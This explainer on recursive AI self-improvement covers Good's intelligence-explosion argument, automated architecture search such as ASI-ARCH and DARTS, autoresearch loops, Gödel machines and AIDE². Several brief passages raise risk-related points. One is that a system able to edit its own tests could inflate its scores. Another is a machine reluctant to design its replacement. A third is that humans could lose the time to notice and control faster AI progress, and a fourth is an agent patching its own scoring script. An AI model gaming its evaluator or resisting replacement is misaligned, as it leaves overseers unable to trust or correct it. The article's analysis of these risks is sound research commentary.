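# AI systems that improve their own architectures: recursive self-improvement in physical and subjective time

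## What does it mean for an AI system to improve its own design?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a more capable AI system, which then does the same. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He expected it to end in an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. People who debate recursive self-improvement today often mean different things by it, because "improve" and "itself" can each be interpreted in several ways.

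### Networks, weights and scaffolds

These AI systems use neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a passage of text in numerical form, performs a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces an output, such as a guess at the next word.

A toy network could estimate the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number, multiplying its age by another, and adding the results. The two multipliers are the network's weights, and the plan, "multiply each input, then add", is its architecture. If a designer wants an extra square metre to add more to the price of a new house than to the price of an old one, no choice of weights will achieve this, so the designer has to change the architecture.

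A network gets its weights from a training run, in which a program shows it examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights or more, and a single run can use thousands of chips for weeks. The amount of calculation involved is called compute, a word also used loosely for the chips themselves. The architecture is fixed before the run starts and the run produces the weights, so a new architecture usually needs its own training run.

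A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Developers make it useful by wrapping it in a scaffold (some sources call it a harness), which is code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold might let the model run a program, read the error message and try again. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

### The parts an AI could improve

An AI that worked on making AI better could work on any of these:

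| Part | Example of a change | What it takes to put the change to use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A circuit that does more operations per second | Manufacturing |
| Architecture | A new way of connecting a network's layers | Usually a new training run |
| Training method | Better examples, or a better rule for adjusting weights | A new training run |
| Weights | More training for an existing network | A further, often shorter, run |
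| Scaffold | Clearer instructions, a new tool, a better memory | Editing and testing code |

Toner, Beers and colleagues count all of this as AI research and development in *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research on self-improving agents uses narrower categories. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates methods that change the model from those that change the scaffold, then divides scaffold changes into prompts, memory, tools and whole scaffolds. Many agents change only the model or only the scaffold. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that can change both its scaffold and its weights, and contrasts it with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 agent that rewrites its own code around a fixed model.

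Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), adds the evaluator, meaning the tests and judges used to decide whether a change is an improvement. The evaluator belongs on the list because a system that can change its own tests can raise its scores without improving.

How far a system can improve depends on which parts it can change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that any fixed set of weights has a best achievable result, which no scaffold the model could write would beat. If so, an agent that edits only its scaffold must eventually level off, and further improvement requires changing the weights or the architecture. The assumption is plausible, but the paper does not prove it. The paper also warns against taking frozen weights as evidence that a system has already reached its limit.

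In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) does not count it as self-improvement when a system acquires more memory of the kind it already has, because the extra memory does not make it better at improving itself. Engineering a faster kind of memory would count. He expects better hardware mainly to make a system faster, and new algorithms to make it better at improving itself. In practice these effects are hard to separate, since a lab with faster chips can run more experiments and so find more algorithms. A new architecture can have either effect. It may let a network learn something the old one could not, or it may do the same work in fewer operations, in which case the network mostly just runs faster.

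### Editing itself or building a successor

An agent that rewrites its scaffold edits itself in a fairly literal sense, since the same weights run again under new instructions. An AI that designs a new architecture produces a separate network, with its own separately trained weights, and leaves itself unchanged. Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

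The distinction matters less for the loop as a whole, which only requires each designer to be better than the last. Yampolskiy points out that repeated rewriting might leave little of the original code in place, and suggests the term "Recursive Source-code Improvement" to avoid the question of what the "self" is. The practical difference is how soon the improvement can be used, since a rewritten scaffold can run as soon as it passes its tests, while a successor with a new architecture must first be trained.

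Writers also disagree about what makes self-improvement recursive. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires a system to take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version for later work and later improvements. Yampolskiy's standard is stricter because the system must also get better at improving itself. His example of a process that falls short is a program that speeds up other programs, applied repeatedly to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, but after a few more passes it stops getting faster.

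*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Yampolskiy's scheme to current systems. It places automated architecture search in the weaker class. In this kind of search, a program proposes network designs, trains and tests them, and uses the results to propose better ones. According to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the stronger class.

AI companies use the term even more loosely. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of quotations, including one from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the labs' productivity starts to compound. Something close to the prosaic version already exists. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*,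 Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

### Partial and full automation

Clark's two versions differ largely in how much of the work people still do. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that accelerates the work, and "full automation" for AI systems driving the entire process. They also divide the work into engineering and science. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design the experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get compute. The two jobs overlap, but an AI can be very good at the engineering while people still choose the research direction.

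Partial automation can shorten a project only by the time the automated work used to take. If engineering takes half the time on a project and AI cuts that half to nothing, the project still takes half as long as before, and no further improvement in engineering will shorten it.

Cunningham also quotes a scale from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that helps describe the stages between a coding assistant and full autonomy. At "adequacy", machines could just barely keep a field going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing all the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity.

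In late 2026, the leading labs say AI systems write much of their code, and several say AI systems write most of their new code. No disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND.

### Good's argument

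The classic case for expecting an explosion once machines can do all of this work takes up only a few lines of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
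4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one, the starting point for self-improvement, for twice the cost.

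The argument depends on the premise that each machine can design a better one. Steps 1 and 2 support this premise for a single round. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a designer who far surpasses people can presumably improve on it. These steps don't show that the second or third machine can design a better one. Good does not state the repetition in step 4.

Even if every machine designs a better one, as the premise requires, an explosion may not follow. Suppose each machine designs one that is 10% better on some scale of ability. After 25 rounds, the latest machine is almost eleven times as good as the first. But if the gain halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%. An explosion therefore also requires that the gains not shrink too fast. The philosopher David Chalmers made this condition explicit in 2010 as the "proportionality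 thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Yampolskiy notes that Chalmers' version of the argument assumes this thesis, and says the fundamental open problem of the field is whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

In a 1962 chapter, Good acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that none existed. He guessed that all this would arrive in 1978. In a note at the end of the chapter, the editor raises a separate objection, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress.

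### Physical and subjective time

Good counts his steps in rounds of improvement and doesn't say how long a round takes. But in 1962 he explained that by "explosive" he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen, with medicine making giant strides every month. That is a claim about physical time, the time measured by clocks and calendars, which is the same for people and machines. Good also expected electronic components to run about a million times as fast as neurons, and a machine with even a small fraction of that advantage would fit far more thinking into each month than a person can.

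Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind does, and the term implies nothing about whether the machine feels anything. The speed ratio is the number of years of human-equivalent thinking that one running copy of an AI does in one physical year. In a 2025 definition in Cunningham's collection, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden imagine replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Each copy has a speed ratio of 30 and does two and a half years of thinking in a month. Together, the 30 copies do 900 times as much thinking as the person they replaced, but adding copies doesn't raise the speed ratio of any one copy.

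AI progress can double its pace by the calendar without speeding up for the AI itself. Suppose an AI with a speed ratio of 1 takes twelve months to design its successor. The successor thinks twice as fast and makes the next advance, of the same size, in six months. Progress has doubled its pace by the calendar, but six months at double speed is twelve months of thinking, so both advances took the same amount of thought. If the successor had instead run at four times human speed, those six months would have contained two years of thinking, and progress per unit of thought would have halved even though the calendar pace still doubled.

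Calendar time matters most to anyone who has to notice a change and respond to it. Toner and colleagues name two main ways in which automating AI research could raise the risks of AI: people could have less time to notice, understand and intervene, and they could lose understanding and control. A safety reviewer who has six months instead of twelve has half the time, however much thinking the AI did in those months. Subjective time helps to explain where the acceleration comes from and how long it could last. If the number of copies is fixed and each advance takes the same amount of thought, the calendar pace can rise only as long as the AIs keep getting faster. If each advance instead takes less thought than the one before, the AIs are getting better at research, and the pace could keep rising on the chips the lab already has.

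## How does automated architecture search work, and what has it found?

Researchers began automating neural network design years before language models could write useful code. Every automated architecture search has a space of possible designs, a rule for picking which one to try next, and a test that scores each design.

It would be easy to search for the best design of the house-price network from the previous section. The search space might contain six designs, since the network can add or multiply its inputs and have one, two or three layers. The program could train all six on a thousand past sales and measure each one's error on two hundred others. But a network with ten layers and eight options for each layer has about a billion possible designs, and testing any one of them takes a training run. For a search of that size, the program needs a good rule for choosing which designs to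 try and a way to test them that takes little compute.

### Choosing from a fixed menu

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller wrote each design for an image classifier as a list of choices: how many pattern detectors each layer should have, how large they should be, and which earlier layers should feed into it. A program trained each classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured its accuracy on photographs it had not seen. Reinforcement learning used that accuracy as a reward, making the controller more likely to repeat the choices behind high-scoring designs. The search went through 12,800 designs and used 800 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, for about four weeks, or roughly 22,400 GPU-days. The best design was about as accurate as the best human-designed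 networks of the time.

In 2019, Esteban Real and colleagues, also at Google, published a method that replaced the controller with evolution. Their program kept a population of designs. At each step it took the best of a small random sample, changed one operation or connection, trained the result, added it to the population and removed the oldest member. A search tried about 20,000 designs and used about 3,150 GPU-days.

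DARTS, a method that Hanxiao Liu and colleagues published the same year, needed about four GPU-days because it didn't train each design separately. It builds one oversized network in which every connection computes all the candidate operations and blends the results. Ordinary training tunes the proportions of each blend along with the network's weights. At the end, the program keeps the operation with the largest share on each connection and deletes the rest. However, an operation that does well in a blend may not do well alone. The compute figures for these methods come from different chips and search spaces, so they are only roughly comparable.

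As Safdar and Saadeldin point out in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people fixed the search space in advance in all of these methods. They did this for practical reasons: a program that joined operations at random would use nearly all its compute on networks that crash or learn nothing, and DARTS can only blend operations that someone has listed. But a search can't find an architecture outside its space. Choosing detector sizes and connections could never have led Zoph and Le's controller to the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind most of today's language models.

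### Writing the design as code

A language model can write a network as a program, so nobody has to list the possible designs beforehand. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, the largest search of this kind discussed here, which looked for better forms of linear attention. A standard transformer compares each token (a word or fragment of a word) with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation.

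The search started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers, and repeated these steps:

1. The program picks one of the ten best designs so far as a parent, and four from the next forty as further examples.
2. A language model reads summaries of these designs, along with relevant entries from a library that the team distilled from about 100 papers. It writes the code for a modified design and an explanation of the change.
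3. Automated checks and further language-model calls reject near-copies of earlier ideas and code with obvious faults, such as letting the network see the token it is supposed to predict.
4. The program trains the design as a small network with 20 million weights, on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and tries to repair it. A monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline.
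5. The design gets a score with three equal parts: how much it lowers the loss (the network's prediction error), how much it raises accuracy on a set of tests, and a language model's opinion of its novelty, efficiency and elegance.
6. A language model compares the result with those of related designs and writes an analysis, which later rounds can use.

People still limit what the search can change. Their instructions require every design to avoid comparing every token with every other, and to keep the same inputs and outputs so that it fits into the surrounding DeltaNet code. The search can therefore rewrite one kind of layer quite freely, but it can't produce a network that works in an entirely different way.

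The scoring rule also affects which designs the search favors. It compresses large gains in loss and accuracy so that neither can dominate the score. After about 900 experiments, further gains barely changed those parts of the score, so the search depended more on the language model's judgment. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage more varied designs.

### What ASI-ARCH found

ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments at the smallest size, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The team retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. At that size, each of the 105 beat Gated DeltaNet, a later human-designed variant of DeltaNet, by 0.27 to 2.48 percentage points in average accuracy. Five designs went on to a final round with 1.3 billion weights and 15 billion tokens. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of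 them for the small experiments.

The final round used eight accuracy tests that had guided the search and six new ones. The table gives the two main human designs and three of the five finalists.

| Design | Designer | Eight tests from the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | People | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 | People | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet (best finalist) | ASI-ARCH | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
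| HierGateNet | ASI-ARCH | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet (weakest finalist) | ASI-ARCH | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's margin of 0.34. The weakest finalist came out below Mamba2.

These comparisons train every design on the same amount of text, but not for the same computing time. The five finalists trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used roughly one and a half to two times as much memory. In the time the finalists needed, DeltaNet could have trained on about a fifth to a half more text, and would presumably have scored higher. So the 0.97-point advantage overstates what a lab would gain from the new design on a fixed budget, and the published figures don't show whether any gain would remain.

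Xu and colleagues also report that the number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost linearly as the experiments went on, and conclude that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. But the standard for counting a discovery stayed the same. Once a search has found a few designs that beat a fixed baseline, many small variations on them will beat it too, so the count can rise steadily even if the best design barely improves.

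### Gains on small models may vanish at scale

Architecture searches run on small networks because they have to test so many designs, but the leading labs want designs for networks thousands of times larger. A small network might struggle to learn something that a large one learns without help. A component that supplies the missing ability would then do very well in the search but be useless in the large network.

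ASI-ARCH gives some support to this worry. The design with the highest test accuracy at 20 million weights beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that size, but by only 1.28 at 340 million. The design that came first at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 at 20 million. Among the human designs, Gated DeltaNet was almost a point ahead of DeltaNet at 340 million weights but more than half a point behind at 1.3 billion, on a somewhat different set of tests.

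At 340 million weights, all 105 designs still had a lower training loss than Gated DeltaNet, and loss is a much steadier measure than test accuracy because it averages over very many predictions. The system also turned patterns from its best designs into general rules and applied them to three other families of network, where the selected variants gained 0.35 points on Mamba2, 0.14 on HGRN2 and 2.05 on GLA. So the small experiments found designs that helped somewhat larger networks, but were a poor guide to which would help most. The team that built ASI-ARCH made all of these measurements, though it has released the code and the 105 designs for others to test.

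A network of 1.3 billion weights is still much smaller than frontier models. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, warns that what matters when training 124 million weights is probably very different from what matters at 100 billion or more. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors submitted 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Muon, a rule for adjusting weights that was invented in the contest, was later used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. People rather than an automated search invented Muon, but it shows that a contest on a tiny network can produce something useful for a very large one.

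Small tests can also miss good ideas. METR cites work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Such an innovation would show little advantage in a network of 20 million weights, so a search that screens designs at that size would probably discard it.

### Repeated testing selects lucky results

Scores vary even when nothing important has changed, because each training run starts from different random weights and each test contains only a sample of the possible questions. A search that keeps the highest of many scores therefore tends to keep one that was raised by luck.

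Suppose a search tries 100 designs that are all exactly as good as the baseline, with a true score of 50. Luck shifts each measured score, with a standard deviation of 1 point, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 49 and 51. The highest of the 100 will be about 52.5 on average, which would look like a gain of 2.5 points. If the winning design were trained again and tested on new questions, it would score about 50.

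More searching makes this worse. If all such designs were equally good, the best of 10 would score about 51.5 and the best of 1,773 about 53.4. The record score would climb quickly and then more slowly, much as it would if the designs were improving.

A standard deviation of 1 point is roughly right for ASI-ARCH's small networks. The search used 500 questions from each test, and the reported score averages seven tests, so the choice of questions alone would give that average a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Using the same questions for every design would cancel some of this variation, but random starting weights add more. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the luckiest of 1,773 equally good designs would lead by about 2.7 points. The actual leader was 4.09 points ahead, so luck probably doesn't explain all of its lead. But luck could explain much of the lead's fall to 1.28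 points at the next size, and the published scores aren't enough to distinguish this from a real effect of scale.

The usual remedy is to evaluate the winners on tests that weren't used to choose them, as Xu and colleagues did with six new tests. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the old tests and 0.29 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues treat the second figure as confirmation that the gains are real, but we would also expect a drop if the search had picked lucky designs. However, Mamba2, which the search did not pick, also dropped, from 0.71 points ahead of DeltaNet on the old tests to 0.13 behind on the new ones, so the new tests may be less sensitive to improvements of this kind.

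The six new tests are also too small to settle whether the best finalist is better than DeltaNet. One of them, QA4MRE, has 120 questions, so two answers on it move the six-test average by 0.28 points, slightly more than the finalist's entire lead. Training each finalist several times from different random weights would help show how much of the lead is luck, but the paper gives a single score for each.

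In searches over scaffolds, chance variation in scores can also look like improvement. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a system that improves both a model and its scaffold, using 102 tasks to decide which changes to keep. The same model with the same scaffold solved 61 of the tasks in one run and 66 in another. A program comparing only those two scores might have recorded an improvement of five tasks. Because the 102 tasks guided the search, the paper does not call them a test set, and it measures the final result on separate benchmarks.

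### Autoresearch and its five-minute experiments

In *autoresearch*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) reduced automated research to a loop that runs on one GPU. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the test, and nobody changes it. The second contains the whole network and its training procedure, and the agent may edit any of it. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes. The agent makes a change, trains the network for five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change and builds on it if the score has improved, and otherwise restores the previous version. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

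The score is the average number of bits the network needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Better predictions need fewer bits. The fixed time limit penalises slow designs, because they get through less text in five minutes. ASI-ARCH's comparisons had no such penalty. But the limit also favours designs that learn fastest at the start, and the best design on one type of chip may not be the best on another.

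The agent must not be able to alter the test that scores it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) applied similar loops to three training problems and lowered the error score on one of them by 0.81%. The experimenters measured results outside the code that the agents could edit. They also checked the agents' edits on the other two problems for tampering and found no changes to the timing or scoring code.

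Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster. This partly answers both objections, because changes that were lucky or worked only at the original size would not have sped up the larger model. The 11% figure doesn't show how many of the 20 changes helped.

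Keeping or reverting each change can also go wrong when scores are noisy. If a useless edit gets a lucky score and the agent keeps it, later edits have to beat that score, and the agent may reject some that help. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent for aerospace control problems that guards against this. It first runs an unchanged baseline several times from different random starting points to measure how much the score varies. It accepts a change only if the gain exceeds that variation by a set margin, and afterwards removes the accepted edits one at a time to find out which ones matter. The repeated runs use compute, so the agent can test fewer ideas on the same budget.

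*Beneath the Diff* (2026) found that agents working in Karpathy's framework proposed a narrower range of changes as a run went on. During roughly the first 60 attempts, the agent tried changes to the architecture, the data, the weight-adjustment rule and the methods that stop a network from memorising its examples. An overnight run of 100 experiments would go well past that point.

### Training the agent that proposes the changes

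In Karpathy's version, the agent learns only by reading its instructions and earlier results, and its weights stay fixed. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes a system that also trains the agent. Each experiment produces a reward based on the change in the network's score, and reinforcement learning uses it to adjust the agent's weights so that it proposes better edits. Zoph and Le trained their controller on the same principle, but this agent can make any change to the training code.

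The paper reports these results after one night on a single GPU, with lower scores being better:

| Method | Experiments | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Human-tuned starting point | 1 | 2.847 |
| Random search over settings | 93 | 2.791 |
| GPT-4o as the agent, with no further training | 88 | 2.734 |
| AutoResearch-RL | 101 | 2.681 |

If the figures are right, random search achieved a third of the total gain, so the human-tuned starting point was not hard to improve. Returns also fell quickly. The first 101 experiments lowered the score by 0.166, and the next 2,046, run over the rest of the week, lowered it by another 0.073.

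There are good reasons to doubt the paper's figures. It gives one score per method, with no repeat runs. It describes changing the weights of Claude Sonnet 4, the agent's starting model, but Anthropic has not released those weights to the public. It says that stopping bad runs early allowed 1.35 times as many experiments, but its formula and inputs give about 1.5. Its novelty bonus is largest for edits that resemble earlier ones, which is the opposite of the bonus's stated purpose. The paper also offers a proof that the best score never gets worse, but this is true of any program that remembers its best score, even if its improvements come only from luck. Jain and colleagues' method is plausible, but someone else would need to reproduce the results before they could count as evidence that it works.

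### A ten-week search by one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin, at University College Dublin, gave a single language-model agent an architecture problem and recorded what it did for about ten weeks. The agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours and tested roughly 100 ideas, one at a time, with the same keep-or-revert rule as autoresearch. People wrote the brief and occasionally stepped in to fix faults, add tools, change the dataset or push for bolder ideas. Otherwise, the agent decided what to try, wrote the code and interpreted the results.

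The problem was to design an image network that could compare only channels, which are the features a network computes across the whole image, such as edges or textures. Most vision transformers compare different regions of an image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this problem partly because a language model would have seen few ready-made solutions.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, but much of the improvement came from repairing a weak starting point. About 80% of the gain came from the agent's first idea, which was to add a feedforward layer, a standard part of almost every transformer that the starting design lacked. The network also grew from 1.7 million to 5.8 million weights during the search.

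The easy gains were gone after 13 ideas, and only six of the next 29 helped, by an average of 0.17 points each. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers and encouraged it to change the code as well as the settings. The share of its ideas that involved new code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy began to rise again, though in small steps. Since they changed the tools and the instructions together, we can't tell from this run which change made the difference.

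Some of the agent's findings reversed when it moved to a harder dataset and a larger network. On CIFAR-10, turning off mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had raised accuracy by 0.68 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and with a network almost four times as large, turning mixup back on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. Two other settings reversed in the same way. The agent had carried its old choices into the new problem and rechecked them only after a person told it to. Because the dataset and the size of the network changed together, either could have caused the reversals.

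On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the agent tried 18 ideas and kept two. Accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%, while the network grew by a fifth. A gain of 0.26 points from single training runs could easily be luck, and the extra weights alone might have produced it. The brief had suggested repeating runs from different random starting points, which would have helped show whether the gain was luck, but the agent never proposed this.

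Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the agent's caution on the keep-or-revert rule. The rule makes the agent discard any design that is worse at first, even if two or three more changes would have made it the best so far. It also prevents the agent from developing several designs side by side, as evolutionary search and ASI-ARCH do. But the rule doesn't explain all of the caution. Late in the run, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, then proposed another small variation on the current design. The study covers one run on one problem and doesn't compare the agent with a human researcher on the same task.

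### How new the ideas are

Searches that write code have so far mostly combined and adapted known ideas, though they could in principle find something as unfamiliar as the transformer was in 2017. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of each component in ASI-ARCH's designs. It attributed 51.7% to the library of human papers, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments, and 10.1% to new ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the share from new ideas fell to 6.6% and the share from earlier experiments rose to 44.8%. A language model's guess about where an idea came from is weak evidence, but the designs fit the pattern. The best ones relied on gates, which control how much information passes along each path, and on convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens. Both were widely used long before the search began.

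Agents have performed similarly in the NanoGPT contest. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a version of the contest that fixes the architecture. It found that they were very good at tuning settings and combining existing methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. In the main contest, AI agents shared credit with people for four records up to April 2026, and METR rated none of the ideas behind them as deep. METR also says that recent human records look much the same, and that four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people do.

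Combining known ideas can still produce large gains. METR estimates that shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21-fold of the contest's 31-fold speed-up. Even without inventing anything, an agent that could find every such improvement overnight might save a lab a lot of work.

None of these architecture searches became recursive, because the designs they found did not improve the models doing the searching. ASI-ARCH's main search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, whose architectures stayed the same throughout. Its largest new network had 1.3 billion weights and was not used in later rounds. For the search to become recursive, a lab would have to build one of these designs into a model large enough to do research, and that model would have to be better at finding the next design.

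## Does a system that improves itself get better at improving itself?

The architecture searches in the previous section were not recursive, because the networks they found never took over the design work. The improver is the system that proposes changes, and the target is the system it changes. In a fully recursive system, each improved target becomes the next improver, but a better target isn't always a better improver. For example, a model that has learned to answer more chemistry questions may be no better at redesigning an agent.

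### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would change itself only when it could prove that the change was worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formal statements can refer to themselves. As Schmidhuber (2003) describes it in *Gödel Machines*, the program has three parts:

- Axioms, which are formal statements describing the hardware, the program's own code and whatever is known about its environment.
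- A utility function, which is the quantity the program should make as large as possible, such as the total reward it expects to receive.
- A proof searcher, which works systematically through possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular rewrite would increase utility.

The program then carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of its code. Schmidhuber's later overview, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), points out that a rewrite could even destroy the proof searcher if the proof showed that this was best.

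The proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search for a different rewrite, not only that the new code is better than the old. This requirement is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. It also means that a rewrite could qualify even if it only made the machine better at improving itself. For example, installing a faster proof searcher could raise utility just by finding later rewrites sooner.

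Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, because it is so hard to prove that a change would be useful. A mathematician can prove that one sorting method always takes fewer steps than another. But whether a new architecture will predict text better depends on weights that training has yet to produce and on text that no set of axioms describes, so researchers find out by training the network. Even when a proof exists, the machine might have to search through an impossibly large number of candidates to find it. Some useful rewrites might also have no proof, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine would have to ignore those rewrites.

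### Replacing proof with tests

Later systems make a change, test the result and keep it if the score is good enough. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built around a coding agent. It picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works well enough. Because the archive keeps many versions, a later agent can descend from one that was never the best. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

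Zhang and colleagues treat self-modification as a coding task, so an agent that writes better code should also be better at rewriting itself. This is plausible, but a coding test measures the ability to self-modify only indirectly. The 2026 Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by choosing parent agents based on how well their descendants perform, since the agent with the highest score may not produce the best descendants.

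The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which are part of how it improves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents make the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

Tests are much easier to obtain than proofs, but a lucky score or a flawed test can lead a system to accept a harmful rewrite. A Gödel machine with correct axioms would never accept such a rewrite.

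### How AIDE² rewrites a research agent

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI describe AIDE², a system for improving an agent that does AI research, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Because the agent does AI research, the test is closer to the work of self-improvement than fixing a set of software bugs would be.

The research agent receives some code and a score to raise, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. A second agent, the improver, rewrites the research agent. It can change how the agent chooses what to work on next, what goes into its prompts, what it remembers and which solution it submits. The research agent's model, Gemini 3 Flash, stays the same, as do its budget and the rule for accepting a new version. Each round works as follows:

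1. The improver reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
2. The new version works on tasks of three kinds: training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. It can see a public score for each solution it tries.
3. When the budget runs out, it submits one solution per task, and the program scores these on private data.
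4. The average private score, over several runs of each task, is the version's grade. If this beats the best grade so far, the new version becomes the one to rewrite next.

The fixed budget prevents a version from earning a higher grade by spending more. The private data guards against versions that learn to raise the public score without producing better solutions. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score, so a loop that used only public scores might have accepted them.

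### The eight-day run

The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites, about one every two hours. The program accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Luck could explain some of the seven. If all 100 agents had been equally good, about four would have set a new record on average, but only one or two of those in the last three-quarters of the run, because early records are easier to beat. The actual run had five in its last three-quarters, which suggests that the improver was building on real gains.

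Many of the accepted changes fixed weaknesses in a simple starting agent. That agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into its prompts. In some runs on later benchmarks, the prompts grew past the model's limit and the run stopped. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it takes its best solution and continues it under a different strategy. It also replaces the full history with a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark.

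Some of the new code had no effect. The final agent has a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

The final agent also contains a patch for one task's private scoring script, which had crashed whenever even one test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair rather than an exploit, which seems right. But it shows that an agent's code could affect the scoring of its own work, and some of the rise in the grade may have come from the repair.

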